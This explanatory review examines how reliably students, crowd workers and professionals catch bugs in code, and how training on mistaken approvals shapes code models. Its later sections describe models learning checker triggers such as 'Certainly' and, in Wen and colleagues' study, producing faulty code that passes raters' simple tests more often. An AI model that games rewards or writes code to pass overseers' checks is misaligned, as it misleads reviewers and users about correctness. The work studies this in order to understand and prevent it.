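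### Not running the program, or running it on easy inputs

Running a program can save a reviewer from tracing it by hand, but few of the Munich students seem to have run the programs they reviewed. Only 11 of the 215 reviews that Strickroth and Azaiz read mention an attempt to run or test the program, though other reviewers may have done so without saying it. Still, 31 programs in the sample had genuine syntax errors, and in 15 of these cases the reviewer mentioned none of them, even though a compiler would have rejected the program within seconds. Another 27 reviews contained phrases such as "seems to work" or "in my opinion", which Strickroth and Azaiz read as a sign that the student had not checked very thoroughly.

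The form in that course had no download link, so reviewers had to copy the code into a programming environment. But this inconvenience does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Students in the 2024/25 course could download the files, yet they did so only 43 times across 622 reviews. Those who did were considerably more accurate.

Running a program helps only if the reviewer chooses an input on which it fails. Bijlsma, Doorn and colleagues (2021), in *How do students test software units?*, asked 31 first-year students in the Netherlands, who had learned to program but not to test, which inputs they would use to check four small functions. One function takes a list of daily temperatures and returns the length of the longest period of frost. It contains a deliberate error: the counter for the current period starts at −1 instead of 0. A day without frost resets the counter to 0, so the error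 disappears if the list begins with a mild day:

| Temperatures | Correct answer | Function returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3, −1, −2, 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −1, −1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 |

The last row shows a second error. The function compares the current period with the longest one only when it reaches a day without frost, so it never counts a period that lasts until the end of the list. Bijlsma and colleagues mention only the wrong starting value in their description of the exercise, so apparently even people who write a faulty function on purpose can overlook an error in it.

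Almost all of the students' test sets were far from complete. Most students tested the happy path, meaning input on which nothing unusual happens. Bijlsma and colleagues counted 33 test sets that contained nothing else, ten of them for the frost function. One student proposed only a list with at least one temperature below zero, which may or may not reveal an error. Another listed four cases, including a list that begins with frost, which would have caught the wrong starting value.

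In an earlier study by Edwards, which Bijlsma and colleagues summarise, students in a data structures course wrote tests that ran on average 95.4% of the branches in their code, a branch being one of the paths a program can take at a decision. But when Edwards pooled all these tests and ran them on every student's program, they found only 13.6% of the bugs. The tests mostly ran the code with inputs on which it worked.

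Every starting number exposes the omission in the Collatz assignment, so the choice of input cannot explain the approvals there. Nor can it explain why nobody mentioned "BOOM!". A reviewer who ran one of these programs and still approved it must have either failed to compare the output closely with the assignment or decided that the difference did not matter. The series 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 looks reasonable on its own. In a survey by Kolikant, cited by Bijlsma and colleagues, 69% of college students said they would accept reasonable-looking output from a complicated calculation without checking it by hand. Only 1 of 29 students agreed when Bijlsma and colleagues asked the same question, but many of the 29 then proposed only easy tests, so what students say about how carefully they check is a poor guide to what they do.

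For raters of AI-written code, the choice of input probably matters more. If a developer first removes programs that fail a few basic tests, raters will see few errors that appear on every run. The remaining faults will resemble the one in ChatGPT's function for finding common elements, which returned the right order for small numbers. Wen and colleagues observed that paid raters tend to write only a few simple tests. Such tests are likely to miss these faults.

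### Overlooking an error or forgiving it

A reviewer may also notice an error and decide that it does not matter. Kolikant and Mussai (2008), in *So my program doesn't run!*, asked 159 high-school students to judge whether algorithms were correct and interviewed seven of them. The students treated correctness as a sum of parts, so if some of an algorithm's operations were right, they called it "partially correct" and rarely incorrect. Kolikant and Mussai trace this view to school grading, where a program earns points for each part that works. The view also fits the way the students checked the algorithms, going line by line to see whether each operation met some part of the task, a check that every line of the Collatz loop would pass.

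Four of the six algorithms contained errors. According to *So My Program Doesn't Run!*, the students recognised these errors, so their lenient verdicts cannot have come from oversight. Kolikant had found something similar in an earlier experiment with programs that printed the expected output but, for some inputs, also printed something extra. Many students called these programs relatively correct because they worked for many inputs.

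These results do not fully explain the wrong approvals in Munich. A student there who considered a program partially correct could have given it three points out of four, which Strickroth counted as a rejection. A reviewer who saw the error and still approved the program must have thought it too small to deduct even one point.

The ratings alone cannot show how often this happened, but other data help. In the Collatz assignment, 12 reviews gave a program without the starting number full marks for correctness but only three points for completeness. These reviewers seem to have noticed that something was missing and penalised it as mildly as the form allowed. If most of the other reviewers had noticed it too, more of them would probably have done the same, or at least mentioned the number in their comments. But 114 reviews gave full marks for both, and few comments in the smaller sample mentioned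 the omission. The students' ratings of their own work also suggest that they missed the errors, because they gave full marks to their own faulty programs at least as often as to other people's, and kindness to a fellow student cannot explain that.

Other evidence suggests that some reviewers were lenient. One reviewer in the sample wrote that a missing class made a full review impossible, but still gave full marks for correctness and completeness. More importantly, in one assignment of the 2024/25 course, some reviewers could see the unit test results, including the expected and actual output, yet they rejected only 40% of the faulty programs. Strickroth suggests that they may have found the test output hard to interpret, may not have trusted it, or may have considered the programs good enough. Only the last explanation is leniency, and his data cannot distinguish between the three.

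When Strickroth also counted three points out of four as acceptance, the results hardly changed. This suggests that reviewers rarely used three points as a mild penalty for a small error. It does not show what reviewers who gave full marks had noticed.

Oversight is the more likely explanation for the Collatz programs and the reversed sort order, where the output clearly differs from what the assignment required. Leniency is more plausible for "BOOM!", which even Strickroth's own unit test accepted. A researcher could distinguish the two by asking reviewers to list every difference they can find between a program and its specification before giving a verdict. A reviewer who listed an error but still gave the program full marks would be showing leniency, whereas an unlisted error would be an oversight.

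### Time and confidence

In the 2024/25 course, students spent longer on reviews that got overall correctness right (a median of 272 seconds) than on those that got it wrong (194 seconds). The effect was small, and it does not show that slower reading leads to better verdicts. Of the 226 wrong verdicts, 206 were approvals of faulty programs, and an approval takes little time to write. The right verdicts include 110 rejections, many of which came with an explanation of what was wrong. Reviews with longer comments took more time, and in the earlier Munich sample, comments averaged 39 words on incorrect programs and 15 on correct ones. Some of the extra time may therefore have gone into describing an error after the reviewer had found it. The times also include any breaks, because Strickroth measured from when a student opened the form until they submitted it.

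The reviewers rarely doubted their verdicts. They rated their confidence at an average of 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 4, and more than half chose the highest value, but only 60% of their verdicts on overall correctness were right. Strickroth does not report confidence separately for right and wrong verdicts, but the average for wrong verdicts must have been at least about 3.1. Across all 622 reviews, the ratings fall short of the maximum by about 205 points in total, and the average for the 226 wrong verdicts would be about 3.1 even if they accounted for all of those points. A teacher or developer who rechecked only the doubtful reviews would therefore miss many of the wrong ones.

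## Crowd workers, end users and professionals, with human-written and AI-written code

The Munich students missed about half of the faulty programs they reviewed. On one crowdsourcing platform, unscreened workers flagged a fifth of the errors they were shown, while workers who had passed a short test flagged nearly nine in ten. These workers were not judging whole programs, though, and what reviewers judge also affects the result, so comparing studies is risky.

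### Crowd workers checking a single result

Pastore, Mariani and Fraser, in *CrowdOracles*, asked whether anonymous workers could check the expected results in automatically generated tests, a chore that programmers tend to avoid. The software that generates these tests cannot determine what a program should do, so it records what the program actually does. If a faulty addition function always returns 0, the generated test will list 0 as the expected result of 5 plus 3. Someone has to read these recorded expectations, called assertions, and pick out the wrong ones.

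The researchers planted errors in Java's standard class for stacks (a stack is a pile of items from which a program always takes the top one) and generated tests from the faulty versions. One test began like this:

```java
Stack stack0 = new Stack();
assertEquals(false, stack0.empty());
```

The first line creates a new stack. The second is an assertion that the stack is not empty, which is wrong because a new stack contains nothing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a platform for small paid tasks, saw the whole test and could click on any method to read its official description. For each assertion they chose one of four answers: it is right, the description does not give enough information to tell, it is wrong and should be removed, or it is wrong and should be replaced with a version the worker typed in. To set the gold label, Pastore and colleagues ran each test on the original class,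 without the planted error, and checked the failures by hand.

Anyone on the platform could take the first batch of four tests, which had nine assertions, six of them wrong. Fifty workers judged each test, and they recognised wrong assertions only 20% of the time. Pastore and colleagues point out that a random choice among four answers would be right 25% of the time. If the 20% includes both answers that mean "wrong", the workers were even further below chance, because random answers would have flagged half of the wrong assertions.

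Pastore and colleagues do not report how the workers did on correct assertions, but we can estimate it from their other figures. The workers gave 450 answers, 50 for each of nine assertions, and 38% of these, or about 171, were right. About 60 of the right answers were for wrong assertions (20% of 300), which leaves about 111 right answers out of 150 for the correct ones. The workers therefore accepted roughly 74% of the correct assertions and failed to flag 80% of the wrong ones, though some of that 80% may have been "can't tell" answers. Workers who accepted every assertion without reading it would have been right 33% of the time, only five points less than the actual result.

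For the second batch, workers first had to pass a qualification test with three short examples about a Java list, two of which contained a mistake. Passing required 60 of 100 points, which a worker could earn by correctly judging whether each example was right or wrong, without fixing the mistakes. Twenty workers who passed then judged each of 21 tests for the stack class, with 50 assertions in total, and four tests for more complicated classes with real bugs from public bug reports.

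| Workers and material | Correct assertions accepted | Wrong assertions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unscreened, stack class | about 74% | 20% |
| Screened, stack class | 526 of 572 (92%) | 371 of 428 (87%) |
| Screened, complicated classes | 53 of 85 (62%) | 43 of 55 (78%) |

These rates are approximate. The stack tests contained 23 wrong assertions, so 20 workers should have produced 460 judgements of them, but the published counts add up to 428.

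The screening test closely resembled the task, so it selected people for the skill that the researchers then measured. The 87% shows that such people exist on the platform, but it is weak evidence of what a lay person can do. The unscreened workers accepted a task that was beyond them, even though they could read it in full first. Screening also slowed the collection of answers, which gives a developer who needs many ratings quickly a strong reason to skip it. Pastore and colleagues typically received 20 unscreened answers per test within 4 hours, but waited 4 days for the first five screened answers and 26 days for fifteen.

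On the complicated classes, the workers became worse mainly at accepting correct assertions, whereas the Munich students had erred towards acceptance. Pastore and colleagues conclude that a worker in doubt prefers to call an assertion wrong. In their example, a test creates a table with an "initial capacity" of 174. The assertion gave the resulting capacity as 3, which was correct because this library uses the number only for a rough calculation. Many workers read the description, expected 174 and rejected the assertion. This group had only seven assertions, so one misleading description can change the rates a lot.

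The workers also tended to make the same mistakes. Pastore and colleagues had 20 workers vote and required 60% agreement. The vote was never wrong on the stack class, but on the complicated classes most of the workers agreed on the wrong answer for two of the seven assertions.

It is unclear why crowd workers rejected code when in doubt while students accepted it. The workers had reason to expect errors, because they had just passed a test in which two of the three examples were wrong and had been told to check and fix assertions. They were also judging a machine's output, so they had no reason to accept it out of kindness to a classmate.

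### Claims about every possible run

An assertion is much easier to judge than a program because it concerns a single case whose input the test already supplies. In *Understanding User Understanding*, Staats, Hong and colleagues gave 30 participants a task closer to ordinary code review, which was to judge invariants, statements that should hold on every run of a program. A tool called Daikon generated these statements by monitoring many runs of a program and listing whatever was true in all of them. In an invented example, no test run puts more than ten items on a stack, so Daikon might list "the stack holds at most ten items" as an invariant, although nothing in the program prevents an eleventh. To reject it, a reviewer has to think of a run that was not among those tests.

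The participants were graduate students at one South Korean university and undergraduates at another, and some had worked in industry for several years. Each received one of three Java classes, with 35 to 150 statements, and first wrote invariants by hand to become familiar with the code. They then judged 84 to 127 generated invariants, of which 65% to 83% were correct. Staats and colleagues could not prove which invariants were correct, because none of the roughly ten proof tools they tried worked on the classes and invariants in the study. Instead, they looked for counterexamples to each invariant with 100,000 random tests and a second set of random tests from a program they had written for the purpose, and they also examined the invariants by hand. They counted an invariant as correct if they found no counterexample, though a rare one could still exist.

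On average, participants misjudged between 26.1% and 58.6% of the incorrect invariants, so they detected between 41% and 74%. This range runs from slightly below the Munich students' detection rate to far above it. For correct invariants, the abstract gives an error range of 9.1% to 31.7%, while the introduction gives an upper end of 39.8%. By either figure, participants accepted at least 60% of the correct invariants.

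Staats and colleagues found no strong link between how well participants did and their grades, their years of experience, the complexity of the class or the form of the invariant. Some participants were evidently better at the task, because those who judged the difficult invariants well also did well overall. With 30 people spread over three classes and two universities, the researchers could have found only a fairly strong link, so experience may help somewhat.

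In an earlier experiment by Nimmer and Ernst, which Staats and colleagues discuss, 33 participants usually found it easy to remove incorrect invariants. They had a second tool, which analysed code without running it and flagged statements it could not confirm. Staats and colleagues left out such tools because testers cannot count on having one. The contrast suggests that much of the earlier participants' success came from the tool, although their programs were also smaller.

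These groups should not be ranked by their detection rates, because their tasks differed. The crowd workers compared one result with a description, the Korean students took the code as given and judged statements about it, and the Munich students judged whether the code did what an assignment required. The errors also came from different sources: small deliberate changes to a working class, overgeneralisation by a tool, and beginners' mistakes. Only the comparison between screened and unscreened workers on the stack class is reasonably safe, because the platform, the class and the form of the question were the same.

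### Why end users can approve a program after checking every result

An office worker who runs a script written by a chatbot and looks at the result does much the same as the crowd workers did with each assertion. She may even do it better, since she doesn't depend on a technical description. But she has to choose the inputs herself, which limits what she can detect.

A hypothetical script is meant to give a 10% discount on orders of 100 euros or more, but the model that wrote it used "more than 100" instead of "at least 100". A shop manager tries orders of 40 and 250 euros, works out both prices by hand, and finds that the script got them right. She made no mistake in checking, but only an order of exactly 100 euros would reveal the error.

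A simple calculation separates the two parts of the problem. Let $f$ be the share of inputs on which a program fails, $q$ the chance that the user notices a wrong result when she sees one, and $k$ the number of inputs she tries. If she picks inputs at random and judges each result independently, her chance of detecting the fault is

$$1-(1-fq)^k.$$

Suppose the program fails on 5% of inputs and she tries five. If she notices wrong results as reliably as the screened crowd workers did on the stack class ($q = 0.87$), she detects the fault 20% of the time. Perfect judgement ($q = 1$) would raise this only to 23%, while trying 50 inputs with $q = 0.87$ would raise it to 89%.

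| | Program fails on 5% of inputs | Program fails on every input |
|---|---|---|
| Five inputs, $q = 0.2$ | 5% | 67% |
| Five inputs, $q = 0.87$ | 20% | almost 100% |
| Five inputs, $q = 1$ | 23% | 100% |

Real users probably do worse than the first column suggests, because they tend to choose ordinary inputs, as the Dutch students did when they tested the frost function. They may also misread the same kind of result each time, in which case checking five results helps little more than checking one. The Collatz programs belong in the second column because they failed on every starting number.

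High detection rates for single results therefore do not apply to programs that fail only occasionally. The 87% from the crowd study is not an estimate of how often an end user would catch a subtle error in a script.

### Students repairing AI-written code

Beginners seem to be quite good at repairing faulty AI-written code once a test has shown them that it is faulty. Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) observed this in an introductory C programming course in Auckland, which they describe in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*. They were worried that students have little reason to read what a model produces, because current models usually solve beginners' tasks correctly. They also cite research in which students often submitted AI-written code with hardly any changes.

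To solve this, the researchers put bugs into correct code before students saw it. A student described a task in words, and GPT-4o-mini wrote a program, which the platform ran against hidden tests. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged, with its "natural bug". If it passed, the platform asked the same model for up to five versions with a small, realistic error (an "injected bug") and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the tests. If none did, the student received the correct program.

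The injected bugs were often tiny. A program that adds binary numbers started the carry at 1 instead of 0, and one that finds the last zero in a list returned a position one too high. Other programs ran a loop one step too far or reversed a comparison. Student reviewers and testers in earlier studies often overlooked these kinds of errors.

In this course, however, the platform showed students whether the code was wrong. When they ran a program, they saw whether it had passed and, if not, a test case it had failed. They could edit the code or write a new prompt as often as they liked. The instructions also warned them that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully. Of 1,037 enrolled students, 917 tried at least one of the five tasks. The figures below describe what students did when the first program they received for a task was faulty.

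| | Natural bug | Injected bug |
|---|---|---|
| Edited the code first | 45% | 68% |
| Wrote a new prompt first | 52% | 31% |
| Edits that produced a working program before any new prompt | 63% | 92% |
| Median size of the edit | 24 characters | 4 characters |

The 92% figure is the most useful of these for judging the students' own skill. Pădurean and colleagues also report that 90% of all first responses to injected bugs succeeded, but this includes students who wrote a new prompt. For those students, the researchers counted a success if the model's next program would have passed before the platform injected a bug into it. This mostly measures the model, which had already solved the task once.

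The gap between 63% and 92% does not mean that natural bugs are harder to spot, because they can also be harder to repair. An injected bug sits in a program that was previously correct, so changing a few characters can fix it. A natural bug may come from a prompt that described the wrong task, and then much of the program may need replacing. Pădurean and colleagues caution against attributing the difference to the type of bug.

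Together with the peer-review results, these figures suggest that beginners' main difficulty with small errors is noticing them. Similarly, when the screened crowd workers flagged a wrong assertion and supplied a replacement, the replacement was right in 87% of cases for the stack class and in 19 of 20 cases for the complicated classes. Pastore and colleagues suspect that only good programmers noticed the errors in the complicated classes, so their skill may explain part of the success there.

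Part of the success in Auckland may have a similar cause. Students needed to solve only two of the five tasks for credit, and just 214 attempted the hardest one, binary addition, which about half of them completed. They could also edit and rerun a program several times before the researchers counted the attempt as a failure, so some may have found the right change by trial and error. A repair also does not show that a student would have rejected the same program without the test result. The study provides no detection rate because no student judged unlabelled code.

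About 52% of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix. About 64% said they understood their own code better than code from a model, and fewer than 6% disagreed. Reviewers of AI-written code start with this disadvantage because they didn't do the reasoning that produced the program.

### Whether experience helps

Some researchers have concluded that novices review as well as more experienced programmers. Pirttinen, Kangas and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Students' Peer Reviews to Crowdsourced Programming Assignments*, split 613 students in Helsinki into two groups at 20 hours of previous programming experience. The students reviewed programming exercises that other students had invented, rating eight statements such as "code is clean" and "model solution corresponds to assignment". Students who agreed with one statement tended to agree with certain others, and this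 pattern was much the same in both groups.

That result cannot show that the groups were equally accurate, because Pirttinen and colleagues did not compare the ratings with any gold label. Two groups can give the same pattern of ratings even if one misses twice as many errors. The exercises also contained few outright errors, since the system rejected any whose code did not compile or failed its own tests. The 20-hour threshold for experience was also low. The Auckland peer-review data, in which strong students agreed with tutors much more closely than weak students did, are better evidence on this point.

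The most recent evidence on professionals in this group concerns agreement between reviewers. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied 52 patches, or changes meant to fix a bug, that an AI system at Google had written for five bugs. Each patch passed the test that had previously failed. But for three earlier repair tools that the paper cites, only 52% to 63% of the patches that passed the tests were correct, so three of the researchers judged each of the 52 patches as valid or invalid. They had the bug report and a known correct fix, and each wrote down their own criteria before judging.

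They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.31. Kappa compares the agreement that raters reach with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the observed share of agreeing pairs of verdicts and $P_e$ the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. When three raters give yes-or-no verdicts and accept a share $p$ of the patches overall, the share of patches on which they split two to one is

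$$s = 3\,(1-\kappa)\,p\,(1-p).$$

Shi and colleagues do not report $p$, the share of patches the raters accepted, for this test. If the raters accepted half of the patches, they disagreed on about 52% of all patches, and if they accepted 70%, they disagreed on about 43%. These professional developers therefore probably disagreed on nearly half of the patches, even though they could see the correct fix.

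Shi and colleagues name four causes of this disagreement: different views of what caused the bug, different tolerance for unnecessary changes, different standards for qualities other than function, and misunderstandings of the code. Only the last is clearly a failure to read the code correctly. In one of their examples, a program reads a variable that has no starting value. A valid patch has to set the value in the right file, use the value that means "not set", and not just work around the problem in the test. One rater may require all of this, while another may accept a patch because it removes the error message.

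Raters also reached different verdicts when they judged the same patches by a colleague's criteria instead of their own, with a kappa of only 0.35 to 0.49 between the two sets. Three new raters who all used one carefully written set of criteria for each bug reached a kappa of 0.66. By the formula above, they would have split on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the patches, about half as many as before.

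Disagreement among raters puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong. Shi and colleagues later had three raters judge 115 patches with shared criteria, and the raters were unanimous on 70.4% of them. At least one verdict must have been wrong on each of the other 34 patches, which makes at least 34 wrong verdicts out of 345, or about 10%. The true figure could be much higher, because all three raters may have been wrong on some of the patches they agreed on.

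Comparing these professional developers with the Munich students would be unfair, because the developers saw only patches that had already passed a test. Raters who judge code after an automatic filter also see only code that has passed, but they usually have neither a known correct fix nor the developers' training.

### Useful code and correct code

Professionals often rate code highly even though it fails its tests, which does not necessarily mean they missed the bugs. In *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2023) recruited 49 professional programmers at a large technology company and analysed the answers of 46. They excluded the other three because they were among the fastest participants and did worse than chance.

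Each programmer worked through 12 small Python tasks. For each task, they saw the description, the unit tests and two programs. One program was a correct reference solution and the other was written by an AI model, but the programmers weren't told which was which. They first rated how equivalent the two programs were. The interface then revealed which program was the model's, and they rated how useful it would be as a starting point and how much effort it would take to correct.

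The programmers rated 90 (42%) of the 213 AI-written programs that failed their tests as at least "somewhat useful". Of the 77 programs that passed, they rated only 2 below that level. In one example, a function that counts even and odd numbers fails its tests, but a programmer can fix it with a short addition that takes the absolute value, which makes it a good suggestion for someone who would otherwise write the function from scratch.

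The 42% is not an estimate of how often faulty code is useful in practice. Dibia and colleagues deliberately chose many problems on which a program's test result conflicted with its similarity to the reference solution. For the largest model they tested, such conflicts made up 30% of an ordinary sample, and the researchers raised the share to about two thirds, which brought in more programs that were wrong but nearly right. The models also date from 2022 or earlier and failed most of these tasks.

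Expected effort had a correlation of 0.94 with the usefulness ratings, compared with 0.87 for perceived equivalence to the reference solution. Both figures are probably somewhat high because the same person answered all three questions within a few minutes. But they fit the idea that programmers judge code by how much work it saves them. Dibia and colleagues also tried an automatic score that gives full marks to programs that pass the tests and partial credit to failed programs that resemble the reference. This score matched the usefulness ratings better than the test result alone (a correlation of 0.70 instead of about 0.61).

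These programmers' ratings of equivalence had a correlation of only 0.66 with the test results, even though they were professionals who could see both the tests and a correct solution. Dibia and colleagues do not report how many failing programs the programmers rated as fully equivalent, so their detection rate cannot be calculated. Some of the mismatch may have arisen because programmers noticed faults that the tests missed. The tasks came from the same collection as the ChatGPT function for finding common elements, which passed all its tests but was wrong.

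A high usefulness rating means something different when the reviewer does not know that the code is faulty. The programmers in this study had the correct solution beside the faulty one and knew what they would have to change. A beginner or an office worker who gives the same rating may be planning to use the program as it is. The rating alone does not show whether the reviewer missed the error or saw it and thought it easy to fix. Giving partial credit was sensible for the programmers because they were asked about usefulness, whereas the high-school students who called faulty algorithms "partially correct" were asked about correctness.

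The wording of the question therefore determines what a set of ratings can show. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, Szych and Schwerk (2026) asked volunteer developers to review three AI-written programs that build a family tree of species from their DNA. The review form has 14 statements about structure, comments and ease of use, such as whether names are clear and whether the code would be easy to modify. None of the statements is about whether the program works, which Szych and Schwerk tested separately.

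The three programs under review had passed only three, four and five of the seven correctness tests, even after one of the authors fixed errors that stopped some of them from running. An automatic quality checker had still given all three its top grade for reliability, security and maintainability. The instructions may have caused some of the failures. All the models failed one test partly because the request to compare "each pair of species" did not rule out comparing a horse with itself. But a developer could praise the names, comments and layout of all three programs without checking whether any branch of the tree was in the right place.

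## What happens when a model is trained on mistaken approvals

Training on ratings pushes a code-writing model towards correct code as long as correct programs receive a higher average reward than faulty ones. If raters have a recognition rate of $r$ and a false acceptance rate of $f$, those average rewards are $r$ and $f$, so $r$ must be larger than $f$. The gap between the two was 34 points for the Munich students, so even ratings as unreliable as theirs would push a model towards correct code on average. But for a particular bug, the gap can be much smaller or absent.

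### Random errors and errors tied to one bug

Suppose that a share $e$ of all verdicts flips at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. They then approve a correct program with probability $r(1-e)+(1-r)e$ and a faulty one with probability $f(1-e)+(1-f)e$, and the gap becomes

$$(1-2e)(r-f).$$

If 20% of verdicts flip at random, a gap of 34 points shrinks to about 20, and if 40% flip, it shrinks to about 7. These errors weaken the signal, but correct code still gets more reward than faulty code until half of all verdicts flip.

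Training on human ratings penalizes a bug less if raters often overlook it. In the Munich Collatz assignment, students approved 83% of the correct programs, roughly 65% of the programs that left out the starting number, and roughly 55% of the other faulty programs. A model trained on these ratings would lose about 18 points of reward for leaving out the starting number, compared with about 28 for most other faults. If the students had approved programs without the starting number as often as correct ones, a model would earn no extra reward for writing programs that print it.

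Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do over a whole training run. They studied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method in which the model writes several answers to the same task and training makes the answers with above-average reward more likely. If $p$ is the share of faulty answers to a task, their model of the process gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{r-f}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

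where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The other terms cannot be negative, so the sign of $r-f$ decides whether faulty answers die out or take over, while its size affects only the speed. The formula also has a limit built in. If the model never writes a correct program for a task, $p$ is 1 and nothing changes, however good the ratings are.

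To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks and flipped the test results at random. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when the gap was positive and fell when it was negative. In practice, though, developers stop training after a limited number of steps, so slower learning can produce a worse model. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, gives the scores from this experiment for a gap of 30 points. The model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code, and 14.6 when most were approvals of faulty code.

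*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found even less damage from random errors in test results. When both error rates rose from 5% to 30%, the best score during training fell only from 0.892 to 0.869. Most settings had a single run, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

People's errors are only partly random, since student graders and crowd workers sometimes made the same misjudgement. Gupta and Joshi call an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to cause systematic errors by producing that property, but not random errors such as misclicks.

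*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), by Egashira and colleagues, shows how much this difference can matter. The experiments used arithmetic tasks and an automatic checker with planted flaws. As Gupta and Joshi report, a model trained with a faultless checker reached an accuracy of 85.6%. When the checker also accepted wrong answers containing the trigger word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it before training.

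Correct answers could earn the reward in these runs too, so the model did not need the trigger to succeed. It presumably learned the trigger because writing one word is easier than solving a problem and works on every task. A subtle bug in a program is a less convenient trigger because it usually fits only one kind of task. Sloppy habits, such as ignoring empty lists, could carry over to more kinds of task.

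### Two rounds of training, worked through

In an invented example, 20% of a model's programs are correct, 50% are visibly wrong and 30% are subtly wrong. Raters approve 30% of the visibly wrong programs and 90% of both the correct and the subtly wrong ones, because they cannot tell those two kinds apart. The developer keeps only the approved programs and trains the model to write more like them. This method is simpler than RLHF but pushes the model in the same direction.

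Of every 100 programs, the raters approve 60, of which 18 are correct, 15 are visibly wrong and 27 are subtly wrong. If the retrained model reproduces that mix exactly, 30% of its programs will be correct, 25% visibly wrong and 45% subtly wrong. The same raters would approve 75 of its next 100 programs, and a second round of training would shift the mix again.

| | Correct | Visibly wrong | Subtly wrong | Approved | False acceptance rate |
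|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60% | 53% |
| After one round | 30% | 25% | 45% | 75% | 69% |
| After two rounds | 36% | 10% | 54% | 84% | 81% |
| After many rounds | 40% | 0% | 60% | 90% | 90% |

The false acceptance rate rises from 53% to 69% and then to 81%, although the reviewers have not become worse. They still approve 30% of visibly wrong programs and 90% of subtly wrong ones. Training has removed most of the faulty programs they would have caught, so they miss most of those that remain. A detection rate measured before training therefore overstates the share of faulty programs that reviewers will catch afterwards.

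This training looks like a success to the developer, and it does improve the model. The approval rate rises to 90%, but the share of correct programs never exceeds 40%. Raters approve correct and subtly wrong programs equally often, so training on their approvals leaves the ratio at two correct programs for every three subtly wrong ones.

The model improves more if the raters' errors are random, even at the same overall error rate. Suppose the raters approve 52.5% of all faulty programs, regardless of the type of bug. In the first round, 30% of programs are correct, as before, but this rises to 42% in the second round and 79% after five rounds, compared with just under 40% in the original example. The two groups of raters have identical detection and recognition rates at the start.

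The outcome would be worse still if raters slightly preferred the subtly wrong programs, perhaps because they look tidier. If raters approved 95% of those programs, the share of correct programs would rise to 35% after three rounds and then start falling.

Training a reward model on the reviewers' verdicts would not correct their mistaken approvals, because training can average out random mistakes but not mistakes that the reviewers share.

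### Training on a stand-in for hurried raters

Wen and colleagues tested whether training makes a model's faulty code harder for people to catch. They trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, an open coding model, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Their ten raters, all experienced in Python, judged programs the model wrote before and after the reinforcement learning.

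Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so instead of human labels, they used an automatic rule chosen to resemble how their raters checked programs. In a pilot study, the raters relied heavily on simple tests, running an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The training therefore rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, defined as the two that the most programs from the starting model could pass.

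This rule matched the raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between different raters. Correctness, measured by the full set of tests, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a developer optimises for something that resembles hurried approval, but not what a reward model trained on these people's ratings would have done.

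For the comparison, raters judged programs from both models on 250 problems. They did not know which model had written a program and never saw the same problem twice.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts among all verdicts | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Faulty programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. The second row covers only problems that both models got wrong, so the 18.3-point rise there is not due to a change in which problems the model could solve. That figure comes from roughly 100 problems, so the true rise could easily be ten points larger or smaller.

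Accepting another faulty program adds a wrong verdict, while accepting another correct one removes one. Overall, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4. If the programs were correct as often as before, these figures suggest that nearly all the additional approvals went to faulty programs.

Wen and colleagues write that RLHF weakens people's ability to evaluate, but the change may have been in the programs rather than in the raters' ability, as in the invented example. The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the starting model's, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Nine of the ten raters still made more errors on the trained model's programs. With so few raters, this result is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.049$).

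Automatic graders can lose accuracy in a similar way. Gupta and Joshi describe one that, like most human raters, had no reference answer to compare with. Its detection rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it graded became stronger.

### What the trained programs looked like

Faulty programs from the starting model typically failed the first test a rater wrote. Faulty programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the rater's tests, which the model had never seen during training. In one case, a rater was completely confident that a program was correct after it passed four of the rater's tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The starting model's program for the same problem failed the rater's first test and passed none of the full set.

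The trained model also made fewer of the errors that raters look for first. In one problem, a program must decide whether a cinema clerk who starts without change can sell 25-rouble tickets to a queue of people holding notes of 25, 50 and 100 roubles. The starting model's program read the notes of the previous two people in the queue, and the raters easily saw that this goes wrong at the front, where there are no previous people. Wen and colleagues say that the program would crash there, but in Python a negative position counts from the end of the list, so it would instead read the notes of people at the back of the queue. The trained model's program had a check for this case but was still wrong, and it passed all five tests that a rater wrote.

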